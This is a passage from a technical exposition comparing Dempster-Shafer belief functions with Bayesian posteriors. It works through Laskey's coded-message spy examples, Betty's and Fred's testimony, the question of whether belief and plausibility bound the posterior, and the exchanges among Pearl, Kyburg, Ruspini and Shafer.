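The message BANANA arrives again. If she used ω₂, there will be no attack, as before. If she used ω₁*, she either found out that there will be no attack or could not tell, so an attack is still possible and Γ(ω₁*) = Θ. The masses are therefore 2/3 on {no} and 1/3 on Θ, as in the first example.

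The Bayesian calculation changes. A spy with the message {no} now sends BANANA whichever code she uses, so the probability of the word given that message is 1. Given the message Θ it is still 1/3. The word is three times as likely under {no} as under Θ, and the posterior odds are

3a : 1.

With equal priors, the posterior probability that the message was {no} is 3/4 instead of 2/3. A Bayesian could get 2/3 in the second example only by starting with prior odds of 2 : 3 on {no}, but those odds would have given 4/7 in the first example. As long as both messages have nonzero prior probability, no Bayesian can give the same answer in both examples.

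No rule can therefore recover the posterior from m and the prior alone. The two examples have the same prior and the same masses, so any formula with only those inputs would give the same answer for both, while Bayes's rule gives different answers. Adding the chances P and the mapping Γ would not help, because these are also the same in both examples. The Bayesian needs the probability that each message would have produced the word, which the construction of m discards.

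Laskey explains how each side would defend its answer. A Bayesian would say that BANANA now gives a stronger reason to expect no attack, because a spy who learned there would be none could have used either code, and nothing else has changed. A follower of Shafer would say that in both examples ω₂ implies no attack and the other code implies nothing about the enemy, so the belief in no attack should equal the chance of ω₂ in both.

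Whether the second example is fair depends on what it is meant to illustrate. In Shafer's original story, each code decodes the text into one message, and his later version also assumes, "for simplicity", that every code yields a single decoded set. Laskey acknowledges that the code ω₁* breaks that rule, but she argues that Shafer's reason for the construction has not changed. He justifies carrying the chances over from the codes to the hypotheses by saying that the word bears on the enemy's plans only through its bearing on the code. If that is obvious in the first example, she argues, it should be no less obvious when two messages share a word.

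The example therefore doesn't fit the coded-message story, though it does fit the general construction, which requires only a set of states with known chances and, for each state, the hypotheses it leaves open. There is no easy way to make it fit the story. One would have to split ω₁* into "ω₁* used on {no}" and "ω₁* used on Θ", so that each part decoded to one message, and then divide the chance of 1/3 between them. That division depends on how often the spy has each message, which is the prior Shafer wants to do without.

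His own requirement of irrelevance gives him a better reason to exclude it. In the second example, a spy using ω₁* sends BANANA on either of two findings, while a spy using ω₂ sends it on only one of them. So BANANA is more likely under ω₁* for every prior that gives Θ nonzero probability. The receiver can see that the word is evidence against ω₂ without knowing how often the spy learns anything, and would knowingly make a mistake by leaving the chance of ω₂ unchanged. In the first example, someone without a prior cannot tell which code BANANA favors.

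Even with this repair, the belief and the posterior differ. With equal priors, the posterior probability of ω₂ in the second example falls from 2/3 to 1/2. A receiver who built the masses from these revised chances would lower the belief in no attack to 1/2. The posterior probability of the message {no} is still 3/4, because half of the remaining 1/2 comes from the case where the spy used ω₁* on that message.

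### Betty and the base rate

Ordinary evidence often looks more like the second code book than the first, since a careless witness may say the same thing whatever has happened. When Betty, who is reliable 90% of the time, says that a tree fell on the car, Shafer's construction puts mass 0.9 on {fell}. Suppose that trees fall on cars on 1% of such occasions, that Betty says what happened when she is reliable, and that when she is unreliable she says "fell" half the time, whether or not a tree fell.

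On 10,000 such occasions, Betty is reliable on 9,000, and on 90 of those a tree falls and she says so. She is unreliable on the other 1,000, and on 500 of those she says "fell". That makes 590 reports of a fallen tree, of which 90 come from a reliable Betty. The posterior probability that she is reliable is 90/590, or about 0.15. An unreliable Betty is also right by accident in 5 of her 500 reports, so the posterior probability that a tree fell is 95/590, or about 0.16. The belief that a tree fell is 0.9, which raises the question of whether belief is a lower bound on the posterior.

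Much of that drop comes from the assumption about what an unreliable Betty says. The next table keeps the base rate at 1% and varies only the chance that an unreliable Betty says "fell". That chance is again the same whether or not a tree fell.

| Chance that an unreliable Betty says "fell" | Posterior that she is reliable | Posterior that a tree fell |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 1/10 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
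| 1/100 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1/1000 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The third row keeps the original 0.9 because an unreliable Betty there reports fallen trees exactly as often as a reliable one does. Her report is then no evidence about her reliability, as Shafer's judgement of irrelevance requires. The first row would fit if Betty were answering a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin. If she volunteers the news, the last row may be closer, since careless people could say many other things and few would mention a fallen tree. In that case 0.9 is too low. The masses, the chances and the base rate are the same in every row, so the example is another proof that m and a prior do not determine the posterior, and this one does not depend on a doubtful code book.

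The belief-function treatment of Betty's case also has an awkward jump. If she says something the listener knows to be false, Shafer agrees that she cannot be reliable, so he gives "unreliable" a probability of 1 and her testimony supports no belief either way. But if she says something extremely improbable, the probability that she is reliable stays at 0.9. The Bayesian probability that she is reliable falls smoothly to zero as the probability of a fallen tree does. If Betty tosses a coin to decide what to say when she is unreliable, it is 0.15 when trees fall on 1% of occasions and 0.02 when they fall on 0.1%.

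Shafer deals with this by treating the improbability as a separate item of evidence. In *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper he wrote in the 1980s, Shafer (2013) describes an acquaintance, Fred, who speaks truthfully 80% of the time and carelessly the rest, and who announces that the streets are slippery. A thermometer with a 99% chance of working shows a temperature at which no ice could form, given the traffic, so Fred cannot be truthful if the thermometer is working. Shafer starts with independent chances for the two, removes the combination in which Fred is truthful and the thermometer works, and rescales. The probability that Fred is truthful falls from 0.8 to about 0.04. So the theory does revise a witness's reliability in light of other knowledge, provided that someone enters that knowledge as evidence. The jump in Betty's case is a fault in the listener's analysis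 if the listener knows that fallen trees are rare and leaves this out, but it is less clearly a fault if the listener has no idea how rare they are.

### Conditioning on all the evidence or on part of it

Laskey calls Shafer's procedure partial conditioning. When a word arrives, the receiver rules out any code that could not have produced it and rescales the chances of the codes that remain. In the spy example both codes can produce BANANA, so their chances stay the same. A Bayesian conditions fully, which means also shifting probability between the remaining codes according to how likely each was to produce the word. Full conditioning therefore requires a joint probability for codes and messages, while partial conditioning requires only the chances of the codes.

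The Bayesian case for full conditioning is that the word gives information about the code and the message together, and a receiver should update on all of it. On this view, lacking a prior doesn't justify updating on only part of it. Laskey says that a Bayesian without a prior would either assume one or work out how the posterior depends on it, as the formula 2a : 1 does. If the Bayesian puts no limits on a, the posterior probability of {no} can be anything from 0 to 1. Shafer's receiver knows no more than this Bayesian but arrives at 2/3. To the Bayesian, that precision can only come from a hidden assumption that the two messages were equally probable. Laskey argues more generally that the implications a probability model would have if specified should hold even when nobody has specified it.

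Shafer attributes the 2/3 to the judgement that the word is irrelevant to the code. The two explanations use the same arithmetic, so the disagreement is about whether a person can make that judgement without having the prior. This seems possible in a single case. Someone who knows nothing about spies might see no reason for BANANA to favour either code, and would struggle to estimate how often spies learn anything. But anyone who makes the judgement for one code book after another, and later accepts a prior, must give equal probability to all the messages that those code books connect, including the vague ones.

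Shafer's example of Fred contains his fullest answer to the demand for a prior. Leave out the thermometer, and let p be the prior probability that the streets are slippery and q the chance that a careless remark of Fred's happens to be true. Then

P(slippery | announcement) = (0.8p + 0.2pq) / (0.8p + 0.2pq + 0.2(1 − p)(1 − q)).

The belief-function answer is 0.8 whatever p and q are. If p and q are both 0.5, the Bayesian formula gives 0.9, and Fred's probability of being truthful stays at 0.8. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.5, it gives 0.5. Betty's first calculation uses the same formula with p = 0.01, q = 0.5, and 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 0.8 and 0.2. Shafer grants that the Bayesian argument is clearly more convincing if he has good evidence for p and q, because it takes more into account. He prefers the belief function if his evidence for them is much poorer than his evidence for the 80%. He expects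 the evidence for q to be weaker than the evidence for p, because people usually know something about the weather but may have no idea how often Fred's careless remarks turn out to be true.

A critic could accept all this and still say that the formula gives the correct probability, even if nobody knows what it is, and that 0.8 almost certainly differs from it. Shafer calls this objection "fundamentally misguided". He says that one can speak of the correct probability only if the situation can be convincingly compared to a game of chance, and a careless Fred may not fit such a picture. In that case, the unknown q would have no true value to measure. This position is coherent but open to a further objection. If there is no fact about how often careless people happen to be right, it is hard to see what justifies a precise frequency for how often people are careless. Shafer would have to reply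 that he has counted how often people are careless but not how often they are right when they are.

Betty's table gives some support to Shafer's more practical complaint that made-up probabilities can outweigh those based on evidence. The 90% is the best-supported number in her case, but it had little effect on the posterior, which ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 as a guess about her careless remarks changed. A Bayesian can use the same table to reply that an answer depending so heavily on something unknown is itself unknown, and that reporting 0.9 conceals this.

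Shafer also doubts that people condition on all their evidence when they claim to. In *Two Theories of Probability*, he tries to work out which of two sections of his house came first, one with an oak floor and one with a concrete floor. His evidence is the stubs of old rafters in the attic, a footing that looks too slight for an outside wall, and an elderly neighbour's hesitant memory that the building was once the office of a small quarry. He had no probabilities for any of this before he found it. He had not even thought of one of the possibilities on his list, that the partition between the sections stood on its own foundation, until he went to look. He could instead assign the probabilities afterwards, pretending not to have seen the evidence, but he thinks this is usually impossible.

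The difficulty is greatest where the evidence consists partly of someone's own thinking. In a paper that Liu and Yager reprint, Shafer imagines a detective who has studied a building and concluded that no outsider could have got in without the watchman seeing. To use Bayes's theorem, the detective must say how likely the study was to reach this conclusion if an insider committed the burglary, and if not. Shafer doubts that these questions always have intelligible answers. In the paper about Fred, he adds that conditioning on more of the evidence makes the job harder, because it leaves more probabilities to judge and uses up the best evidence for judging them.

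These objections are strong against treating Bayes's theorem as a recipe for all evidence, but weaker as a defence of m in the spy example, where the code book is known and the only missing number is how often a spy comes back with one finding rather than another. Many Bayesians would also deny that a probability must resemble a known chance before anyone may use it. Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, treats probability as a degree of belief and argues that it is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty. On that view, a prior over messages needs no random process behind it, so we can assign one even if the sender chose arbitrarily. Lindley challenges users of other methods, including belief functions, to produce anything that probability cannot do better.

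Masses can be built without the clash over keeping the chances if the probabilities on Ω are judged after seeing the evidence. *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (Wilson 2013, first published in 1993) includes this in the definition by requiring that whoever assigns P does so with knowledge of Γ. Wilson notes that Shafer's justification from random codes covers only cases where P has a meaning independent of Γ, and he thinks that in many uses of belief functions it does not. In Betty's case, his requirement means that the listener must judge how reliable she is given what she said. A listener who accepted the assumptions in the first row of her table would put a mass of 0.15 on {fell}, and one who accepted those in the last row would put 0.99 there.

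A mass built in this way is, by construction, the posterior probability that the actual state of the evidence leaves exactly A open, given everything the listener knows. When each code decodes the word to a single message, it is also the posterior probability that the message was A. The two probabilities differ with Laskey's second code book, where under equal priors the mass on {no} would be 1/2 but the probability that the spy's message was {no} would be 3/4.

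## Whether belief and plausibility bound the posterior

Even if m(A) is not a posterior, the posterior probability of A might still lie between Bel(A) and Pl(A). Fung and Chong (2013), in *Metaprobability and Dempster-Shafer In Evidential Reasoning*, describe belief as the minimum probability in a set and plausibility as the maximum. Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, say it is well known that a belief function gives the lowest values in a certain family of probability distributions. Laskey, however, writes that reading beliefs as lower bounds is common and easily shown to be incorrect.

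These statements are compatible because the theorem concerns a family of distributions constructed from the masses and doesn't guarantee that a particular person's posterior belongs to that family.

### Spreading each mass over its set

Dividing each mass m(B) among the hypotheses in B, in any proportions, gives a member of the family, which is an ordinary probability distribution P on Θ. All the mass on subsets of A goes to hypotheses in A, so P(A) is at least Bel(A). None of the mass on sets that do not overlap A goes to hypotheses in A, so P(A) is at most Pl(A).

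Some member of the family reaches each limit. The next table shows this for the mass function on {a, b, c} from the start of the report. Each mass goes to a single hypothesis, chosen first to make {a, b} as improbable as possible and then as probable as possible.

| Focal set | Mass | Destination for the lowest P({a, b}) | Destination for the highest P({a, b}) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.10 | a | a |
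| {b} | 0.05 | b | b |
| {c} | 0.15 | c | c |
| {a, b} | 0.20 | a | a |
| {a, c} | 0.30 | c | a |
| {b, c} | 0.10 | c | b |
| Θ | 0.10 | c | a |

The first choice gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65, so {a, b} has probability 0.35, which is its belief. The second gives 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, so {a, b} has probability 0.85, which is its plausibility. Henry Kyburg uses a similar method in his proof in *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Evidential Updating*. He orders the hypotheses and assigns each mass to the first member of its set.

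Bel(A) is the smallest probability that any member of this family gives to A, and Pl(A) is the largest, so mathematicians call Bel the lower envelope of the family and Pl the upper envelope. The family is convex, which means that any weighted average of two members is also a member.

Sometimes the true distribution does belong to the family. *A Logic for Reasoning about Upper Probabilities* has an example in which red has probability 0.3, while blue and yellow share the other 0.7 in unknown proportions. The corresponding masses are 0.3 on {red} and 0.7 on {blue, yellow}. The probability of blue may be anything from 0 to 0.7, which are its belief and plausibility. Fagin and Halpern describe the general case, in which a chance process picks one of several non-overlapping sets with known probabilities, and an unknown process then picks a member of that set.

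Here m({blue, yellow}) equals the probability that the truth lies in {blue, yellow}, because the focal sets don't overlap. But m({blue}) is 0, although blue may well have a positive probability. The bounds hold because 0.3 and 0.7 are chances of the outcome itself, whereas the chances in the spy example are of the codes.

### What the bound requires

Suppose that a joint probability model covers both Ω and Θ, and that the truth always lies in Γ(ω) when ω is the actual state. Let E be all the evidence, and let Q be the probability distribution over Ω after conditioning on E. If Γ(ω) lies inside A, the truth is in A. If the truth is in A, then Γ(ω) overlaps A. Therefore

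Q(Γ(ω) lies inside A) ≤ P(A | E) ≤ Q(Γ(ω) overlaps A).

The outer terms look like Bel(A) and Pl(A), but they use Q, whereas Shafer's construction uses the original chances P. If conditioning on the evidence leaves the chances of the states unchanged, Q equals P and the posterior must lie between belief and plausibility. If the evidence changes those chances, the bounds in the proof come from a different belief function, the one built from Q. So masses built in Wilson's way, from probabilities judged after seeing the evidence, give bounds on the posterior of the person who judged them.

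Ruspini (2013), in *Approximate Deduction in Single Evidential Bodies*, makes one part of this premise explicit. He adds a "truth function" to the usual construction. It assigns to each state ω the hypothesis that is true in that state, which must belong to Γ(ω). Nobody knows the function, but it puts the truth and the state of the evidence in one probability space, which the inequality above requires. In Betty's case, the states would have to be finer than "reliable" and "unreliable", because a tree may or may not have fallen when she is unreliable.

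### A posterior below the belief

In the first spy example, belief and plausibility can fail to bound the posterior. The word BANANA gives a belief of 2/3 in no attack and a plausibility of 1. Suppose this spy seldom learns that there will be no attack, so the prior odds of the message {no} against the message Θ are 0.1:1. Suppose also that when she learns nothing, the enemy stays in camp only one time in ten.

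On 3,300 missions where she did not find out about a coming attack, her message might be {no} on 300 and Θ on 3,000. She sends BANANA on 200 of the {no} missions, using ω₂, and on 1,000 of the Θ missions, using ω₁. The enemy stays in camp on all 200 of those {no} missions and on 100 of those 1,000 Θ missions. So when BANANA arrives, the posterior probability of no attack is 300/1,200, or 0.25, far below the belief of 2/3. The posterior probability of an attack is 0.75, far above its plausibility of 1/3.

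The inequality still holds if the belief function is built from probabilities conditional on BANANA. Given BANANA, the probability of ω₂ falls from 2/3 to 1/6. A belief function built from that figure gives "no attack" a belief of 1/6 and a plausibility of 1, and the posterior of 0.25 lies between them.

With prior odds of a : 1 and a chance r of no attack when the spy learns nothing, the posterior probability of no attack is

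(2a + r) / (2a + 1).

This is at least 2/3 exactly when a ≥ 1 − 1.5r. Equal priors guarantee the bound, since a is then 1, but the bound can also hold without them. If the enemy stays in camp on at least two-thirds of the occasions when the spy learns nothing, the bound holds for every a. The highest lower bound that holds for every a and r is 0.

The bound can fail in the same way for Betty's testimony. At the earlier base rate of 1%, the posterior is 0.16 if she tosses a coin when unreliable, far below the belief of 0.9, but 0.99 if she hardly ever mentions trees when unreliable. Her statement changes the chance that she is reliable in both cases, but it pushes the posterior below the belief only in the first.

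A weaker guarantee still holds in the spy example. Suppose that after every word the receiver asserts whatever set ω₂ decodes it to. The spy uses ω₂ two-thirds of the time and her messages are true, so the receiver will be right on at least about two-thirds of all missions. In the 3,300 missions, the receiver says "no attack" after each BANANA and is right 300 times out of 1,200. The other 2,100 missions bring CHERRY, which ω₂ decodes to the whole frame, so the receiver's assertion is trivially true. Overall, the receiver is right on 2,400 of the 3,300 missions, or 73%. This is like the guarantee of a confidence interval, which applies to a procedure over many uses and may be badly off for the particular data at hand.

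### Families of distributions that no belief function matches

Every belief function is the lower envelope of a family of distributions, but some families have lower envelopes that aren't belief functions. In *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (1990) gives an example adapted from N. Dalkey. Exactly one of three events will happen, and each has a probability of at most 1/2. Any one event could have probability 0, so each has a lower probability of 0. Any two together have a probability of at least 1/2, because the third has at most 1/2.

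If a belief function had these values, each single event would have belief 0 and so mass 0. Each pair's belief of 1/2 would then have to come from mass on the pair itself. The three pairs would have a total mass of 1.5, but masses must sum to 1. The subtraction formula for recovering mass from belief would give the whole frame a mass of −1/2.

Pearl admits that people seldom know such bounds so precisely, but he gives more ordinary examples. Suppose two coins each land heads half the time, and nobody knows whether some mechanism links them. Any one of the four joint outcomes could then have probability 0. But "the first coin lands heads" and "the first coin lands tails" each have probability 1/2, as do the same statements about the second coin. Each statement covers two joint outcomes, so a matching belief function would need four masses of 1/2. The same problem arises if the coins are known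 to be independent, the first is fair and the bias of the second is unknown. The coins then match with probability exactly 1/2 and differ with probability exactly 1/2, while any one joint outcome could still have probability 0.

Another of Pearl's cases matters more for comparing the theory with Bayes's rule, because it involves likelihoods without a prior. As an illustration, suppose a medical test gives a positive result for 95% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who don't, and nobody knows how common the disease is. Each of the four combinations of result and disease could have probability 0, if everyone had the disease or no one did. The other lower probabilities are:

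| Event | Lower probability |
|---|---|
| The result is positive | 0.10 |
| The result is negative | 0.05 |
| The result is correct | 0.90 |
| The result is wrong | 0.05 |

Each event consists of two combinations, so these figures would again have to be masses, but they sum to 1.10 and masses must sum to 1. A Bayesian who lacks only the prior has a definite family of distributions here, but no mass function reproduces its bounds.

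Kyburg has an example from Teddy Seidenfeld that fails a simpler test. For any two propositions, a belief function must satisfy

Bel(A or B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A and B),

because all the mass inside either proposition is also inside "A or B". The example is an experiment that either tosses a fair coin twice, or draws a coin from a bag in which 40% have two heads and 60% have two tails and tosses that coin twice. Nobody knows how often it does each. Let A be heads on the first toss and B tails on the second. Their lower probabilities are 0.4 and 0.5, and the lower probability of both is 0. "A or B" is certain with a coin from the bag and has probability 0.75 with the fair coin, so its lower probability is 0.75, less than the 0.9 that the inequality demands. Kyburg also states that any closed convex family which passes this test for every pair of propositions corresponds to a mass function.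 That can't be right, since Dalkey's three events pass the test and still match no belief function.

A belief function can give the correct bounds for every event and still lose information about the original family of distributions. Fagin and Halpern consider all distributions on {a, b, c} in which a and b have the same probability, somewhere between 1/4 and 1/2. The lower envelope of this family is a belief function, with masses of 1/4 on each of {a}, {b}, {a, c} and {b, c}. But dividing each mass among the elements of its set can produce a distribution in which a has probability 1/4 and b has probability 1/2, which the original family rules out because a and b must be equally probable.

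### Whether there is a probability to bound

Dempster's terms for plausibility and belief, "upper and lower probabilities", encourage reading them as bounds, although Fagin and Halpern point out that his technical use of "lower probability" is not equivalent to a lower envelope. Kyburg treats convex sets of ordinary probability distributions as the more general representation, with Shafer's mass functions as a special case. He thinks such sets suit what people can learn from data. A statistical sample can support high confidence that an unknown frequency lies within certain limits, even though it doesn't reveal the exact value, and Kyburg takes those limits as constraints on the probability.

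Ruspini, Lowrance and Strat (1992), in *Understanding Evidential Reasoning*, defend the bounds using classical probability. They interpret the calculus as representing ignorance about probabilities by intervals of possible values, and see no need for a subjective or non-probabilistic justification. Their model conditions a joint distribution on the testimony, so the masses come from Q and the bound is a theorem. Because the masses come from Q, their defence doesn't show that Betty's original 0.9 is a lower bound on anything.

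Shafer was disappointed that the argument was still going on in 1992, since he had introduced the name "belief function" to keep people from reading Dempster's numbers as bounds. He accepts the theorem about the family of distributions but asks what its probabilities are supposed to be. When the compatibility relation is transitory, as with Betty's statement, these probabilities are not frequencies, and a made-up series of similar reports would have no connection to his evidence. Ruspini and colleagues say that the missing probabilities cannot be measured, but Shafer replies that "there is no P(A)" to measure.

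Shafer also does not think it helps to call the probability distributions beliefs. Levi interprets a family of distributions as indecision between several ways of betting. Shafer sees no reason why beliefs should be additive when they are not based on frequencies, and he regards the family as superfluous to his assessment of Betty.

Shafer also doubts that such families are available. He says that a sample gives us estimates, tests and confidence intervals, but not the knowledge that the true distribution belongs to a particular set. This contradicts Kyburg, and Shafer is right on this narrow point. A 95% confidence interval may miss the true value, so limits taken from it are not certain to hold, while the theorem's bounds are certain if its premises are true. Kyburg's practice is still a reasonable approximation when the confidence level is high. Shafer also questions whether the frequencies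 we have are relevant to the case at hand. Someone may be able to guess the burglary rate in Los Angeles, but it is doubtful how relevant that rate is to one particular house on a sunny afternoon.

Shafer's position protects his theory from the spy example, because if there is no posterior, it can't fall below the belief. But for the same reason, he can't recommend 0.9 as a cautious estimate of the probability that a tree fell. A Bayesian such as Lindley will always have a P(A), and in Betty's case it may be well under 0.9. So neither view supports the fallback reading in general. If P(A) does not exist, there is nothing to bound, and if it does, the belief is a safe lower bound only when the evidence has not made the helpful states of Ω less likely.

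### Generalized probability and evidence

Halpern and Fagin (1990), in *Two Views of Belief*, trace much of the confusion to two uses of the same mathematics. On one view, a belief function is a generalized probability. Suppose only some sets have known probabilities, as {red} and {blue, yellow} do in the colour example. The "inner measure" of any other set is the largest known probability of a set inside it. The inner measure of {red, blue} is 0.3, because {red} is the largest set inside it with a known probability. Its belief is also 0.3. Used this way, belief and plausibility are bounds on a set's probability.

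On the other view, a belief function represents a piece of evidence. In the 1992 version of the paper, Halpern and Fagin describe evidence as something that turns one probability distribution into another, as an observation turns a prior into a posterior. A belief function of this kind does not by itself give the probabilities of the hypotheses, so it need not bound them. They argue that updating a generalized probability on new information makes sense, but that combining two belief functions by Dempster's rule makes sense only if they represent evidence. They attribute the problems earlier critics had found to mixing the two views.

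Fung and Chong's die example shows that Dempster's rule can turn correct probability bounds into unjustified precision. One sensor records a long series of throws and reports that exactly half came up odd, which gives masses of 1/2 on {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}. A second sensor records another series of throws of the same die and reports that exactly half showed three spots or fewer, which gives masses of 1/2 on {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. Each pair of masses gives correct bounds on the die's chances. Dempster's rule multiplies the masses and intersects the sets, leaving 1/4 on each of {1, 3}, {2}, {5} and {4, 6}. The belief and plausibility of a 2 are now both 1/4, as if its chance were known exactly.

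But the reports imply much less than that. A die that lands only on 1 and 4, half the time each, agrees with both reports, and so does a die that lands only on 2 and 5, so the chance of a 2 could be anything from 0 to 1/2. Fung and Chong explain that the two bodies of evidence aren't independent in the way Dempster's rule requires, because the same die produced both series. Shafer similarly says that the rule is not appropriate if more than one of the belief functions rests on a permanent compatibility relation, in which chance helps to determine the truth itself.

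Kyburg reports an example from Jerry Feldman in which the extra precision of Dempster's rule seems welcome. Suppose 70% of the soft berries in an area are good to eat, and so are 60% of the red ones. Dempster's rule gives a soft red berry a 0.42/0.54, or 78%, chance of being good. The two percentages alone allow any figure from 0 to 100%, since all the soft red berries might be good or none might be. Kyburg shows that an ordinary probability calculation also gives 78% if half of all berries are good, and if softness and redness are independent both among the good berries and among the bad ones. To have a posterior of 78%, someone must therefore believe something beyond the two percentages, such as these assumptions.

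## Mass as the probability of proof, knowledge or a set-valued observation

The mass assigned to A can be an exact probability, not just a bound, if it is the probability of a proposition other than A. That proposition may be that the evidence proves A and nothing stronger, that someone knows A and nothing stronger, or that a test returns the set A. The first two readings come from logic and the third from statistics.

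### The chance that the evidence proves A

Pearl translates Shafer's theory into the language of axioms and proofs. Several sets of axioms, or theories, are possible. One of them holds, but nobody knows which. In the notation used so far, ω is a theory, P(ω) is its probability and Γ(ω) is the set of hypotheses consistent with its axioms. A theory proves A if Γ(ω) lies inside A. Bel(A) is therefore the probability that the axioms prove A, which Pearl calls the "probability of provability", and m(A) is the probability that A is the strongest conclusion they yield. "Proof" here means that the conclusion follows logically, whether or not anyone has written out the steps.

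In Smets's murder inquiry, a witness of reliability 0.7 says that the killer was a man. Suppose the suspects are one woman, Ann, and two men, Phil and Tom, and that a second, independent witness of reliability 0.6 gives Tom an alibi.

| Axioms that hold | Probability | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A man did it, and Tom did not | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | {Phil} |
| A man did it | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | {Phil, Tom} |
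| Tom did not do it | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | {Phil, Ann} |
| None | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | {Phil, Tom, Ann} |

The chance of a proof that a man did it is 0.42 + 0.28 = 0.70. Only 0.28 of this is mass on {Phil, Tom}, because the axioms in the first row prove the stronger conclusion that Phil did it. The chance of that proof is 0.42, although neither witness accused him.

Suppose the second witness says instead that the killer was a woman. The witnesses' axioms then contradict each other if both witnesses are reliable, which has a probability of 0.42. Dempster's rule removes this case and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.58, which gives masses of 0.48 on {Phil, Tom}, 0.31 on {Ann} and 0.21 on the whole frame. Pearl interprets these masses as probabilities of provability, conditional on the evidence being consistent. Anyone who uses the rule therefore needs a reason to rule out a contradiction.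 In Shafer's coded-message example, the reason is that the senders are truthful and two true messages cannot be incompatible.

Whether the axioms prove A depends only on ω, so Pearl's reading needs probabilities for theories but none for hypotheses. To make m(A) a posterior, one has to replace P with Q, the probabilities conditional on all the evidence:

m(A) = Q(Γ(ω) = A).

If we update the original chances P on the evidence, the mass of A is the posterior probability that A is the strongest conclusion available. If we keep P as it was, the mass is a posterior only when the evidence leaves those chances unchanged.

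### Knowledge and truth in one model

Ruspini (1987), in *Epistemic Logics, Probability, and the Calculus of Evidence*, reached a similar reading through the logic of knowledge. In his model, a possible state of affairs describes both the world and what a rational agent knows about it, and the agent knows only truths. His technical note *The Logical Foundations Of Evidential Reasoning* separates a "truth algebra" of propositions about the world, such as "there will be no attack", from an "epistemic algebra" of propositions about knowledge, such as "the agent knows that there will be no attack". Probabilities on the epistemic algebra behave exactly like masses and beliefs, where m(A) is the probability that A is the strongest proposition the agent knows and Bel(A) is the probability that the agent knows A. Since the agent knows only truths, Bel(A) is a lower bound on the probability of A within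 this model.

Given BANANA in the 3,300 spy missions described earlier, the posterior probability of no attack was 1/4, while the mass on {no} built from Q was 1/6. That mass is also a Bayesian posterior, but of the proposition that the spy knew there would be no attack.

The mass describes the knowledge of an ideal receiver who can see ω. With Laskey's second code book and equal priors, the posterior probability that the spy knew there would be no attack was 3/4, but the mass built from Q was only 1/2, because a receiver who found out which code she had used could prove it only half the time. The actual receiver never learns the code and doesn't know whether there will be an attack. Similarly, a listener who hears a reliable Betty say that a tree fell doesn't know from this that it fell, because the listener doesn't know that she is reliable.

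### Pearl's objection

Pearl accepts that Bel(A) is the probability of a real event, but asks why anyone should want it instead of the probability that A is true. He notes that I. J. Good and Levi had made the same criticism of Shafer's random codes. In his example, an engineer diagnosing a faulty circuit normally wants the probability that a component is faulty, not the probability that it must be faulty for lack of any other explanation. Acting on the second probability could lead to poor decisions about which parts to test or replace.

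Some invented figures show how far apart the two can be. A device breaks down whenever one of two components, X or Y, fails. X is to blame in 90% of breakdowns and Y in the rest. A tester for Y works 20% of the time, and otherwise shows "sound" whatever the state of Y. In 1,000 breakdowns:

| Reading "Y is sound" | Breakdowns |
|---|---|
| Tester works, X is faulty | 180 |
| Tester does not work, X is faulty | 720 |
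| Tester does not work, Y is faulty | 80 |
| Total | 980 |

After this reading, X is faulty with probability 900/980, or 0.92, but the reading proves it with probability only 180/980, or 0.18. An engineer who relied on the second figure might keep testing when replacing X would nearly always fix the device. Kłopotek and Matuszewski (2017) argue more generally in *Evidence Against Evidence Theory (?!)* that the provability interpretation gives the chance that a proof is correct, which will usually be lower than the chance that its conclusion is true.

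Pearl also finds a case in scheduling where necessity is what matters. The planners of a construction project estimate the chance that each resource will become unavailable, and they may well want to know how likely they are to be forced to change the design, rather than to change it by choice. Suppose a floor can be steel or concrete, and that steel will be unavailable with probability 0.3 and concrete, independently, with probability 0.2. The builders will have to use concrete with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The probability that they will use it at all is between 0.24 and 0.80, depending on what they choose when both are available.

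Dempster's rule does not suit this case, however. With probability 0.06, neither material will be available and the builders will be unable to finish the floor. The rule would discard this outcome as a contradiction, although nothing rules it out in advance, and raise the 0.24 to 0.24/0.94, or about 0.26.

Pearl repeatedly found that people sometimes want the probability of necessity in planning and prediction, where they have no reason to assume that the evidence is consistent, but seldom want it in diagnosis, where they can assume consistency. He found only one example that justifies both wanting this probability and assuming consistency, the scheduling problem in retrospect. Years after the project, someone asks how likely it is that a decision was unavoidable. The floor exists, so at least one material was available, and given only that fact, the probability is 0.26.

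### Shafer's replies

Shafer first answers that Pearl assumes A has a probability, when sometimes it has none. He also rejects Pearl's distinction between knowledge, which concerns what generally happens, and evidence, which concerns what happened on this occasion. Most of what Shafer knows, such as that his shirt is white or that he is in Maine, has nothing to do with general tendencies. He thinks the distinction makes the division of information into priors and likelihoods look like a fact of nature.

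This reply is weak in the circuit example, where the 90% comes from repair records. It is stronger for Betty's report, because Shafer has no comparable record of trees falling on his car.

Shafer's second reply concerns the word "proof". He worries that the phrase "probability of provability" makes compatibility relations sound permanent, and he points out that Pearl goes on to describe them as representing "stable relationships that govern entities in a domain". Betty's compatibility relation is transitory, so the 90% is not the frequency with which witnesses like her prove that a tree fell on Shafer's car. This objection rules out a simple frequency reading of the proof, but it is less damaging to someone who accepts probabilities for single occasions. On this occasion, Betty's statement proves that a tree fell if and only if she is reliable, so the two events must have the same probability.

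Shafer's third reply is about Ruspini's model, which needs a joint distribution for Betty's reliability, what she says and whether a tree fell. If a second witness, Sally, also reports a fallen tree, the model needs one for her too. According to Shafer, Dempster's rule then holds in general only if "Betty is reliable and says a tree fell" is independent of "Sally is reliable and says a tree fell". He asks why anyone would assume this when both events are correlated with a tree falling.

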